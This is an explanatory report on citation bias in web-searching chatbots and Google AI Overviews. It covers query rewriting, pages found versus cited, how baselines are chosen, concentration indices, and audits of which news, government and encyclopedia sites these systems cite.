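# Citation bias in chatbot answers that search the web: which sources are cited and how this affects fact-checking

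## How a chatbot answers with web sources, and what citation bias means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Without outside sources, a model can use only what it learned in training. Most chatbots can now also search the web. A search-grounded answer is one that a chatbot writes after a web search and bases at least partly on the pages it found. Its citations are the links that the chatbot shows the user as sources.

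The same method produces Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary results on many Google searches. Their audience includes many people who never chose to use a chatbot. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people used AI Overviews, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the number has grown since.

Researchers who study citation bias examine which websites chatbots cite and whether that selection differs from a reasonable baseline. A website can drop out at several stages before the reader sees an answer, and following a single question through those stages helps show how.

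### From question to cited answer

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT, "Do voter ID laws reduce turnout?" Democrats and Republicans disagree about these laws, which require voters to show identification at the polls. Academics, advocacy groups, state officials and newspapers have all written about the laws' effects, so ChatGPT has many pages it could cite.

The system may answer without searching the web. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the model decides whether to search, and when it answers from training alone, it retrieves no websites. Products differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The team also examined conversations that 310 ChatGPT users had donated and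 found a web search in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, about 6%, although the share has been rising.

If the system does search, it seldom uses the user's own words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and it may draw on the user's approximate location or on saved memories from earlier chats. The voter ID question might become "voter ID laws turnout effect study", which favours academic papers, or, for a user in Atlanta, "Georgia voter ID turnout", which favours local news and state government pages. As a result, a newspaper that would have come up for the original wording can be missing from the results. Google describes a similar step, "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads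 to one search on the best herbicides and another on removing weeds without chemicals.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT rewrites users' questions into search queries, using the data its website sends to the browser while it composes an answer. Between March and July 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant 80 questions each, running each question 20 times. In the runs where they could see the queries, none matched the user's wording exactly. When the question was in Chinese, ChatGPT searched only in English in roughly two-thirds of runs, which leaves Chinese-language outlets little chance of appearing in the results. A slower version, GPT-5.4 Thinking, searched in several rounds and averaged nearly 12 queries per answer. After the first round, more than half of its queries contained the "site:" command, which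 confines a search to a website or group of websites, so the model had picked the outlet before it saw the page.

The queries then go to an index, the searchable copy of the web that a search provider stores. A site outside the index cannot appear in the results. To appear in ChatGPT's results, a site must allow access to OpenAI's crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically. For its AI features, Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear with a short extract, and that the site be included through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. A newspaper that blocks crawlers to protect its subscriptions may therefore be missing for reasons unrelated to its journalism. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, says that ChatGPT also uses outside search providers and content that partner publishers supply directly.

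Next, the model receives some of the text from those pages. OpenAI's developer guide describes a setting for how much search material the model receives, and an upper limit on the total. A long report on turnout, with its main finding in a table near the end, could therefore appear in the results but contribute only its opening lines. Models that reason at length before answering can also open a page and search within it.

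The model then writes its answer using both the search results and what it learned in training. It may ignore a page, or use a claim from the page without linking to it. Amani and colleagues traced a "non-trivial fraction" of the claims in answers to search results that the answers did not cite.

The chatbot adds links last. According to Google's documentation, Gemini represents a citation internally as a web address, a title, and two numbers marking where the linked text begins and ends. In the documentation's sample answer, a sentence on Spain's victory in the Euro 2024 football final links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence links to UEFA. The reader sees none of the other outlets that covered the match.

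### Pages found, pages used, pages cited

An audit of citations needs to distinguish the pages that a search returned, the pages that shaped the answer, and the pages that the answer links to. Jiang and colleagues recorded averages that show how much the list of pages shrinks.

| ChatGPT version | Queries per answer | Pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39 | 5.9 |
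| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 19 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 74 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23 | 6.5 |

The 5.2 and 5.4 versions each answered only about 30 questions, and the sets were different, so small differences between rows mean little. The clearer pattern is that GPT-5.4 Thinking found about four times as many pages as GPT-5.3 Instant but cited only two more. Its longer search gave readers few extra sources to check.

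Studies also differ in what they count as "cited". *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT consults 26 pages per question and cites 3. The table shows about twice as many citations for a similar number of pages found. Part of the gap may arise because Jiang and colleagues include supporting pages attached to a chosen reference, whether or not the user sees them as separate links.

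Use is the hardest of the three to observe. OpenAI gives developers a list of every page that the model "consulted", which is often longer than the list of citations, but a model can consult a page and take nothing from it. These logs may also be incomplete. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*. Perplexity's models visited around ten relevant pages per question and cited half of them or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything it visited. The researchers doubted this because 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that were not in its log, and they concluded that OpenAI had probably trimmed the log. A citation doesn't prove use either, because a system can attach a link to a sentence that the model wrote from memory. Most audits therefore study citations, which anyone can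 collect, and provide much less evidence about which pages influenced an answer.

### What counts as citation bias

Citation bias is a systematic difference between the sources a chatbot cites and a stated set of sources chosen for comparison, called the baseline.

Citation bias is systematic, so it can't be judged from a single answer. When Jiang and colleagues repeated each question 20 times on GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages it found appeared in only one of the 20 runs. If a user asks about voter ID once and sees three liberal outlets cited, that is very little evidence that ChatGPT favors liberal outlets in general.

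Whether citations count as biased depends just as much on the baseline. For example, an audit might collect 100 news citations on voter ID laws, of which 50 go to left-leaning outlets, 35 to centrist ones and 15 to right-leaning ones. Compared with an even split between left and right, these citations lean heavily left. But if Google's first page of results for the same questions were 48% left-leaning, 36% centrist and 16% right-leaning, the citations would show almost no bias compared with Google. If only 35% of the pages the chatbot found came from left-leaning outlets, the lean would have arisen when it chose which of them to cite. None of these baselines is neutral, and a claim of bias can be tested only if it names the baseline it uses.

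Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, use the first page of Google and Bing results as their baseline. This baseline can show what changes when people move from a search engine to a chatbot, but not whether Google and Bing were balanced to begin with.

People also use "bias" for four complaints about citations. One is concentration, where a few outlets receive most of the links. Another is political lean, which researchers usually measure by scoring each outlet from left to right. A third is low reliability, where the cited outlets have poor records of accuracy or openness. The last is a lack of claim support, where the linked page does not contain what the answer attributes to it. This problem can occur whichever outlets the chatbot cites.

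These faults can occur separately. If a chatbot answered every question about voter ID from Reuters alone, its citations would be as concentrated as possible, but the source would be reputable and fairly centrist. If it cited twenty partisan blogs, ten from each side, its sources would be politically balanced but unreliable. In either case, the chatbot could also misreport the pages it linked to.

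*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) measured concentration, political lean and quality separately in more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models, collected between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations linked to news outlets. Those citations were concentrated on a small number of outlets and leaned left, but rarely went to low-quality outlets. Calling these systems biased would therefore be accurate about concentration and political lean but misleading about quality.

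Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews in March and April 2026 cited more credible sites than those on the first page of results for the same searches, averaging 0.73 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The citations were also less concentrated on a few sites. But 11% of the claims in the summaries lacked consistent support in the cited pages. The quality of the sources was almost unrelated to whether the claims were supported (a correlation of about 0.05), so citing better outlets would not by itself fix the unsupported claims. The study is good evidence that a summary can cite credible sources and still make claims they don't support. It is weak evidence about political answers, because it followed trending searches, about half of them on sport, and only 162 of its 7,583 AI Overviews concerned politics.

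Early audits examined either whether citations supported the answers or which sources were cited. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four systems, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, examined the kind and origin of 3,448 citations from June 2023. They found that 65% of the citations were to American sources, although the researchers were asking from Canada. They did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers.

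### Why the links matter to a reader

For most purposes, the links are the evidence for a chatbot's answer. Liu and colleagues consider a chatbot trustworthy only if readers can check any statement against the source cited beside it. OpenAI's help page tells users to open cited sources and check that they support the answer. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* recommends clicking the supporting links and trying other search results too.

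The links also limit what a reader who follows them will see. Suppose the answer on voter ID cites three pages, all of them summaries by advocacy groups of the same study. A careful user opens all three and finds that they support every sentence in the answer. If another study reached the opposite result, the user won't find out by checking these pages. It is worth checking whether the answer matches its sources, but doing so doesn't show how the system picked them.

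An ordinary page of search results is also a selection, but a wider one. Using questions built from trending topics in July and August 2025, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 4.3 different web pages in a chatbot answer and 10.3 on a page of Google or Bing results. Li and Sinnamon also point out that a reader can recognise a content farm or an essay-writing service on a list of results and skip it, but in a chatbot's answer, material from that site is already part of the text by the time the reader notices the link.

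## Collecting answers and counting the sites they cite

To audit citations, a researcher puts a list of questions to one or more chatbots, saves the answers with their links, reduces each link to its domain (a link to any Reuters article becomes reuters.com) and counts how often each domain appears. The counting takes little judgement. Published audits disagree largely because their researchers asked different questions or asked them under different conditions.

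### Choosing the questions

The share of links that go to news sites depends heavily on what the researcher asks. It was 9% in Yang's data from spring 2025, where people had asked about anything they liked. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, asked only news questions in October and November 2025. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that journalism made up 40% of the sources cited in the answers. The Columbia Journalism Review cites an analysis by the media software company Muck Rack that put the figure at 49% for queries about recent information. These figures are compatible because questions about other subjects, such as recipes, give a chatbot little reason to cite a newspaper.

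The questions can even determine which outlet is cited most. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT models with web search judged claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. PolitiFact was the most cited site, and 44% to 59% of the answers linked to the article containing its verdict. We can learn little from this result about claims that no fact-checker has examined, because there is no such article to find.

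Researchers can collect questions from real users or write their own. Yang took real questions from AI Search Arena, a public website where people type a question and compare the answers of two AI systems. IPPR had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write its 100 questions. Invented questions make it easy to cover a subject evenly or to ask the same thing about many towns, but they may be tidier than real ones, such as "can i use zofran and bisacodyl together", which appears in *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026).

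Questions from real users can still be a poor fit for a study. Allaham and Diakopoulos wanted American questions on politics, health and the environment. They found 1,325 on politics and health in AI Search Arena and kept 432 after removing those about other countries. Its only environmental questions were requests for the weather, so they took 280 questions from another collection, which people, mostly in France, had asked a specialised climate chatbot in 2023. They also split longer conversations into single questions, so follow-ups lost their earlier context.

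Small changes in a question's wording can also affect how often chatbots cite news sites. In February 2026, Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models about 140 Canadian news articles, with web search switched on. When they asked a general question about the topic, Grok linked to a Canadian news site in 45% of answers and ChatGPT in 29%. When they named the newspaper and added "Please cite your sources", the rates rose to 91% and 59%. Gemini's rate stayed at 69%, and Claude's fell from 66% to 64%. An auditor who asks for sources in every question, perhaps to avoid answers without links, will therefore overstate how often some products link to news sites for ordinary users.

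### Choosing the product, the country and the account

Many audits use the developer interface, which lets a program send questions to a model automatically and cheaply. Bridgman and Owen paid about $252 for almost 22,000 answers, including the cost of having other models label them. But most people use a website or an app, where the company adds its own instructions and search settings.

Bridgman and Owen checked the difference by hand, putting ten questions to the ChatGPT and Claude websites. They asked five of the questions without web search. On one of those, about a strike at Air Canada, OpenAI's model recommended five Canadian news outlets through the developer interface, but the ChatGPT website named none. With search on, the websites and the developer interface gave answers of similar quality. Ten questions are enough to detect a large difference between the websites and the developer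 interface, but too few to rule out a moderate one.

Allaham and Diakopoulos wrote a program that opened each chatbot's website, typed a question, waited until the text stopped changing and clicked the button that lists the sources. Across their 2,848 answers, ChatGPT averaged 14.7 sources per answer, compared with 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. OpenAI's models in Yang's data, which were developer versions from a year earlier, averaged 1.8 links. The questions and models also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the interface, but it is too large to treat "OpenAI" as a single system across studies.

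The interface also affects the form of the links. Bridgman and Owen found that Gemini's developer interface returns addresses that pass through Google's own servers and gives the real destination in the title field. Counting sites by these addresses would attribute all of those citations to Google.

Location changes the results in a similar way. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney found links to Australian media in only about a fifth of Copilot's answers to news prompts (reported in Meade, 2026, *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*). In Yang's data, the user's country has an effect even after adjustment for the topic and type of question. The share of news citations going to outlets with low quality ratings was about 10 percentage points higher for users in India than for users in the United States.

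A chatbot can miss a story because of the language it is written in. When Bridgman and Owen tested the consumer websites of ChatGPT and Claude with two French-language articles, neither chatbot found the one from Radio-Canada, and both found the other only through an English version. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that about 94% of answers to questions from the United States and Canada had at least one link, compared with 86% for questions in Hindi.

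A researcher has to ask the same questions in each language to separate the effect of language from the effect of subject. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) does this for the American midterm elections. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, wrote 20 prompts for each of ten states and put them to six models in English and Spanish, which gave 400 answers per model, half in each language.

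The user account is harder to control because saved memories can shape a chatbot's searches. IPPR switched off all personalisation for this reason. OpenAI lets people search the web with ChatGPT without signing in, so auditors can easily collect answers unaffected by account history, though most regular users probably have an account.

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the nonpartisan American elections organisation States United, tested for personalisation by comparing Google's AI answers in a private browser window with those in an account that had a history of visiting sites sceptical of recent election results. On about 2 February 2026, midway through the study, Google began replacing its written summaries for election questions with plain lists of links. All 79 answers from the sceptical account came after the change, so the data don't show which sites Google's summaries would have cited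 for that user. Compared with link lists from the private window, those answers contained slightly more state government links (1.9 against 1.6 on average) and fewer links to trusted nonprofits (3.4 against 4.5). Other researchers have found no consistent effect of a user's politics on the sites that chatbots cite.

### Repeated runs and sampling error

Jiang and colleagues' repeated runs showed that the same question can produce different links a minute later. In *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, search marketing specialist Chris Green used a similar approach on a larger list, running 1,000 prompts ten times each and obtaining 9,946 completed runs.

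Repeating a question shows how stable its sources are but doesn't widen the range of questions. Eighty questions run 20 times each produce 1,600 answers, but if the 80 happen to favour topics that Reuters covers well, the full set of answers will have the same bias.

The uncertainty therefore depends mostly on the number of questions. Suppose a researcher asks 37 different questions once each, and the chatbot cites Reuters in 19 of the answers, or about half. If the 37 are a random sample of the questions people ask, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 36% to 67%. If the researcher instead asks 370 questions and the chatbot cites Reuters in 190 of the answers, the interval runs from about 46% to 56%, which is about a third as wide.

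This calculation shows that many published differences could be due to chance. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. With 100 questions, the intervals are about 48% to 67% and 43% to 62%. The study is good evidence that both products cited the Guardian often, but it can't show which cited it more often.

Using the number of links, rather than the number of questions, as the sample size makes results look more precise than they are, because links in the same answer tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of links by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of links per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between links in the same answer. With ten links per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 1,000 links are about as informative as 357 independent ones.

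No formula can correct for an unrepresentative list of questions. A company that asks 20 questions about each of 100 towns has 2,000 prompts and will get precise estimates for those 20 questions, but residents may not ask those questions.

### Answers without links

The share of answers without citations varies between audits. In summer 2025, Zhang and colleagues found no cited websites in 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which used news questions, reports that about 12% of Grok 4's answers lacked a link. Among the six models in that comparison, the share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google.

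Allaham and Diakopoulos found no citations in 8.8% of the answers they collected. The share was higher for health (11.6%) than for politics (5.7%).

A site's citations can be reported as a share of all citations ("Reuters received 23% of news citations") or as a share of answers ("the chatbot cited Reuters in 23% of its answers"). Answers without links affect only the second measure. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT cited the Guardian in slightly more of its answers than Gemini did. But the Guardian received 37% of Gemini's links to publishers and only 27% of ChatGPT's, according to Tobitt, because ChatGPT linked to other publishers alongside it.

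Google produced no AI Overview for 39 of IPPR's 100 questions, so IPPR calculated Google's figures from the other 61. Those AI Overviews may not cover the same topics as the other three products' answers. IPPR counted only links within the text, and counted each link once per answer. Including the list of sources at the bottom of each answer could change the shares.

### The outlets that each provider cited

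Yang's study remains one of the largest counts of news citations. Its data come from 24,069 conversations that AI Search Arena collected over seven weeks. In them, 12 models (four from OpenAI, five from Perplexity and three from Google) made 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains. Users could vote for the better answer, and the politics and quality of the cited news outlets had no detectable effect on their votes.

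Yang identified news outlets by comparing the domains with a list compiled from rating organisations, media directories and earlier research. Only 1,795 domains matched, about 2% of the total, and their 32,865 citations make up the 9% counted as news. The list is broad. It includes the health advice site Healthline, the entertainment site Screen Rant and Know Your Meme, a guide to internet jokes, so reporting on public affairs must have received less than 9% of citations.

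The 9% also combines providers that differ from one another. Perplexity's models attach so many links that they supplied 70% of all the citations, so the overall figure mostly reflects their citations. The percentages for individual outlets in the table below are shares of each provider's news citations.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per answer | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| News share of all links | 19% | 8% | 8% |
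| Most cited | Reuters 22.8% | Indiatimes 4.3% | BBC 3.2% |
| Second | AP 12.2% | Forbes 2.5% | Yahoo 2.7% |
| Third | Financial Times 7.0% | Al Jazeera 2.5% | 163.com 2.0% |
| Fourth | Axios 6.7% | CBS News 2.0% | Sohu 2.0% |
| Top twenty combined | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Different news domains | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |

OpenAI's models relied on a few news outlets far more than the other models did. More than a third of OpenAI's news citations went to two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), a larger share than Google's top twenty outlets received together. But most of OpenAI's citations went to non-news sites, and Reuters accounted for only about 4% of the total.

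The Google and Perplexity columns partly reflect who was asking. Indiatimes is an Indian news group, and 163.com and Sohu are Chinese web portals, so they probably rank high partly because some users asked about India or wrote in Chinese. Domains also don't always show who did the reporting, because Yahoo republishes articles from many newsrooms and all of those articles count as Yahoo. Similarly, when Bridgman and Owen asked Claude about a cancelled condominium project, it gave facts from a Toronto Star article but credited Toronto Life, which had published them for free.

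Models from the same provider cited much the same outlets. Yang scored how similar each pair of models was in the mix of news domains they cited, from 0 (no domains in common) to 1 (identical mixes). Scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for models from the same provider and from 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different providers. A user who switches from a cheaper OpenAI model to a more expensive one should therefore expect much the same newspapers, but will probably see different ones after switching to Perplexity.

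Allaham and Diakopoulos's newer data support the same conclusion. The four chatbots they tested cited 26,266 different pages in answer to the same 712 questions, and at most 998 of those pages were cited by more than one chatbot. That may understate the overlap, because one page can have several addresses that differ only in a tracking code.

Later counts confirm part of the pattern in Yang's study. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) classifies 31% of ChatGPT's citations as news and 16% of Perplexity's, so OpenAI's product again cited news at about twice Perplexity's rate. The leading outlets have been less stable. The Guardian received 0.6% of OpenAI's news citations in Yang's data and 27% of ChatGPT's publisher citations in IPPR's British test six months later. The BBC received 0.8% in Yang's data and none in IPPR's. These differences don't establish a trend, because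 IPPR asked for British news, used the consumer product and had a much smaller sample, but they are large enough that the 22.8% for Reuters shouldn't be quoted as a fact about ChatGPT today.

### Measuring concentration

The share of the top twenty outlets is easy to understand, but twenty is an arbitrary number and the measure ignores every outlet below it. Researchers often add the Gini index, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. It is 0 when every cited outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet out of many receives nearly all of them. Yang calculates it as

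$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2U^2\bar{x}}$$

where *U* is the number of outlets, *x*ᵢ is the number of citations to outlet *i*, and *x̄* is the average number per outlet. The top of the fraction adds up the differences between all pairs of outlets, counting each pair twice.

If five outlets have 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations, the average is 4. The first outlet differs from the others by 6, 7, 8 and 9, which add up to 30. The remaining differences are 1, 2 and 3 for the second outlet, 1 and 2 for the third, and 1 for the fourth, which bring the total to 40. Counting each pair twice gives 80. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 4 = 200, so the index is 80/200 = 0.40.

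For news citations, Yang found an inequality index of 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity's index is higher than Google's even though its top twenty outlets received a smaller share of citations. Yang attributes this to Perplexity citing many more outlets than Google (1,430 against 881), a lot of them only once or twice. Each of these outlets has far fewer citations than the leaders, and every such gap raises the index.

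If the chatbot in the five-outlet example also cites five new outlets once each, the most-cited outlet's share falls from 50% to 40%, and a reader would see more variety. Yet the Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

Perplexity's list may be long partly because it supplied more news citations, about 19,800 compared with Google's 5,400, and a larger sample usually includes more rare outlets. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of citations at random from each provider before calculating the index.

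The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, instead squares each outlet's percentage share and adds the results, so large outlets dominate the score and rare ones add little to it. The original five outlets score 50² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 3,250, and adding the five rare outlets lowers the score to 2,160. For Yang's top-twenty lists, the sum is roughly 800 for OpenAI, 63 for Google and 49 for Perplexity. Google now ranks as more concentrated than Perplexity, which is consistent with their top-twenty shares.

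The Gini index also can't distinguish a few equally cited outlets from many. A chatbot that split its citations evenly between two newspapers would score 0, as would one that split them evenly among a thousand. The first chatbot's HHI would be 5,000, far higher than the second's. HHI or a top-ten share is a better guide to how many outlets a reader is likely to meet.

Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated HHI from the ten leading outlets for each product in IPPR's study. On Google's AI Overviews, the BBC's 41% of news links contributes 1,681 points. Nielsen compared the results with British figures from 2017 and found the AI products far more concentrated than any other route to news, including search engines, social media and direct visits to news sites. Nielsen acknowledges that the comparison is suggestive at best. The 2017 online figures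 came mostly from tracking what people visited, whereas IPPR counted the links offered in reply to 100 invented questions.

In newer figures covering all kinds of site, including government sites and shops, Allaham and Diakopoulos found a Gini index of 0.65 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot. These values look less extreme than Yang's, but the difference in scope means the two sets aren't comparable. About 59% of the domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos's data were cited only once, while the top 25 received 23.8% of all citations.

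### Encyclopedias, social media and machine-written pages

Wikipedia was the most cited domain in Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, with 15.2% of the citations that went to the top 25 domains, which works out at about 3.6% of all citations. The same conversion gives about 2% for the leading social media sites, including Reddit and YouTube, and 3.5% for leading academic publishers and research sites. News outlets barely appeared in the top 25. Yang used a broader mix of questions and found that 10% of links went to social media, slightly more than went to news.

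Wikipedia's share can be much higher on particular subjects. States United asked ChatGPT and Google who was running for governor, attorney general and secretary of state in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. ChatGPT's answers averaged 5.6 Wikipedia links for governor and between 6.4 and 6.8 for the other two offices. Its list of candidates for governor was incomplete in 88.9% of answers. ChatGPT may have left out names that were on the Wikipedia page, so this doesn't prove Wikipedia was at fault. Almost none of the answers about candidates linked directly to the state election sites, where a voter could look for the official record of who had filed.

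Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia written entirely by xAI's language model Grok, launched in October 2025 and had more than a million articles a month later. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) refer to reports that chatbots cite it, but they give no count, so its share of citations remains unclear. They asked four language models to rate articles on 1,394 politicians, and the models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles to be biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by a small margin.

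Unlike Grokipedia, many sites don't disclose how they produce their articles. To find machine-written pages among the citations, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it flagged about 16% of them. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true share of AI-generated pages is probably higher. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed about 31% of them. Of the AI-generated pages cited, 97% were outside the 25 most cited domains, so a list of a chatbot's most cited domains would miss nearly all of them. An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, but a reader may find no named person responsible for it.

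### Official sites and local news

In the same data, the government sites among the top 25 domains received about 8% of all citations. This is a minimum because it excludes government sites outside the top 25. The share is far higher for questions about voting or council services.

States United ran its study in two rounds. In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google about how to register to vote and when elections would take place in six states. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 answers to a longer list of questions in three states. The share of answers with factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google, but the two rounds aren't strictly comparable because the questions and states changed.

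The 402 answers contained 3,481 links. Of these, 41.5% went to state and local government sites, 23.6% to nonprofits that States United considered trustworthy, 15% to news outlets and 12.3% to Wikipedia. The remaining 7.6% went to a category that combined open platforms such as Reddit and YouTube with groups known for misleading claims about elections. This category would include a video that a state official posted on YouTube, so 7.6% is not an estimate of misinformation.

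Government sites made up a high share of the links, but States United considered it more important whether an answer directed the voter to the state's own election website. ChatGPT mentioned that site in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. Both figures depend heavily on one question. When the researchers asked for the nearest polling place, which a chatbot can't work out without an address, ChatGPT mentioned the state site 88.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for all other questions.

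After Google switched to lists of links, States United recorded a recommendation rate of zero because the lists had no text in which Google could recommend a site. The number of links per answer rose from 3.7 to 9.6, and the lists in the private window still contained 1.6 state government links on average. Voters could still reach official pages, but without an explanation of which link to trust.

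A British test from October 2026 found an even stronger preference for official sources. Searchable, a company that sells services to help businesses appear in AI answers, asked 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities. The questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport and events. According to *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026), the company sent 30,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two Google search features, and collected 244,725 citations to about 10,000 websites.

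ChatGPT cited council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%, according to Waugh. The same article gives citation rates of 21.2% for local newspapers and 18.8% for national ones. The two figures for local news must have different bases. The 0.9% may refer only to questions about councils, and the 21.2% may be a share of news citations, but neither number is reliable on its own without knowing its base. The ranking is easier to interpret, because only one local title, Wales Online in 18th place, was among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most for these local questions.

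Searchable wrote the questions, and it has a commercial interest in showing publishers that chatbots overlook them. Some of the questions also have an obvious official source. The council's website is the best source for the date of a planning meeting, so the chatbot would not be at fault if the local paper got a low share of citations.

The crime results are more troubling. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime and, by Waugh's account, supplied 57.8% of the material. A police website can confirm an arrest, but anyone checking whether the force ignored earlier complaints about the suspect will need an outside source. In many towns, the local paper is the only organisation likely to have asked.

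## Comparing the cited sites with ordinary search results

Counting citations shows which sites a chatbot cites most, but not whether readers would have found different ones through an ordinary search. To find out, researchers put the same questions to a search engine and compare the two sets of sites.

Ordinary search results are a useful baseline because many people would otherwise have used a search engine. If researchers give the chatbot and the search engine the same questions at the same time, a difference between the sites cited and the sites in the search results can't be due to the choice of questions or the day's news. Researchers also don't have to decide for themselves which sites a good answer would cite.

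But search results also reflect the search engine's choices. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, point out that Google has particularly strict rules for health pages and ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones. A chatbot that cites more commercial health sites than Google does is therefore departing from Google's policy. That policy may be good, but comparing the chatbot's citations with Google's results can't show whether it is.

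Search engines also disagree with one another. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's results with Bing's for 100 questions, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of each list. Google and Bing scored 0.14. Across a much larger set of questions, Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against its AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini. By these scores, Bing differs more from Google than Gemini does, so a difference from Google is not enough to show bias.

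### Measuring the overlap between two lists

Domain overlap is the extent to which two lists contain the same websites. Researchers usually measure it with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sites in both lists by the number of different sites in the two lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose Google's first page for the voter ID question shows eight sites: Wikipedia, the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Brennan Center, the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the New York Times, Reuters and Georgia's secretary of state. A chatbot cites four: Reuters, the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Brookings Institution and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Two of the ten different sites are in both lists, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/10, or 20%. Those two sites are also 50% of the chatbot's list and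 25% of Google's, so a researcher could correctly report any of the three figures as the overlap.

A short list also limits the Jaccard similarity. Even if all four of the chatbot's sites were among the eight on Google's page, the similarity would be only 4/8, or 50%. Comparing pages instead of sites can lower it further, because Google and the chatbot may link to different Reuters articles.

Several teams have compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results, and these comparisons show how much the formula matters. Grossman and colleagues analysed 7,439 questions from December 2025, and Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) used 4,706 queries on subjects from politics to shopping. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000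 searches that people had typed into Google. The table also includes Xu and colleagues' study of trending searches.

| Study | What the percentage measures | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Jaccard similarity of the pages, averaged over questions | 18% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's top five pages that the AI Overview also cited | 44% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | The AI Overview's sites that were in Google's top ten | 47% |
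| Huang and colleagues | Jaccard similarity of each system's 100 most frequent sites | 68% |
| Xu and colleagues | The AI Overview's sites that were anywhere on Google's first page | 70% |

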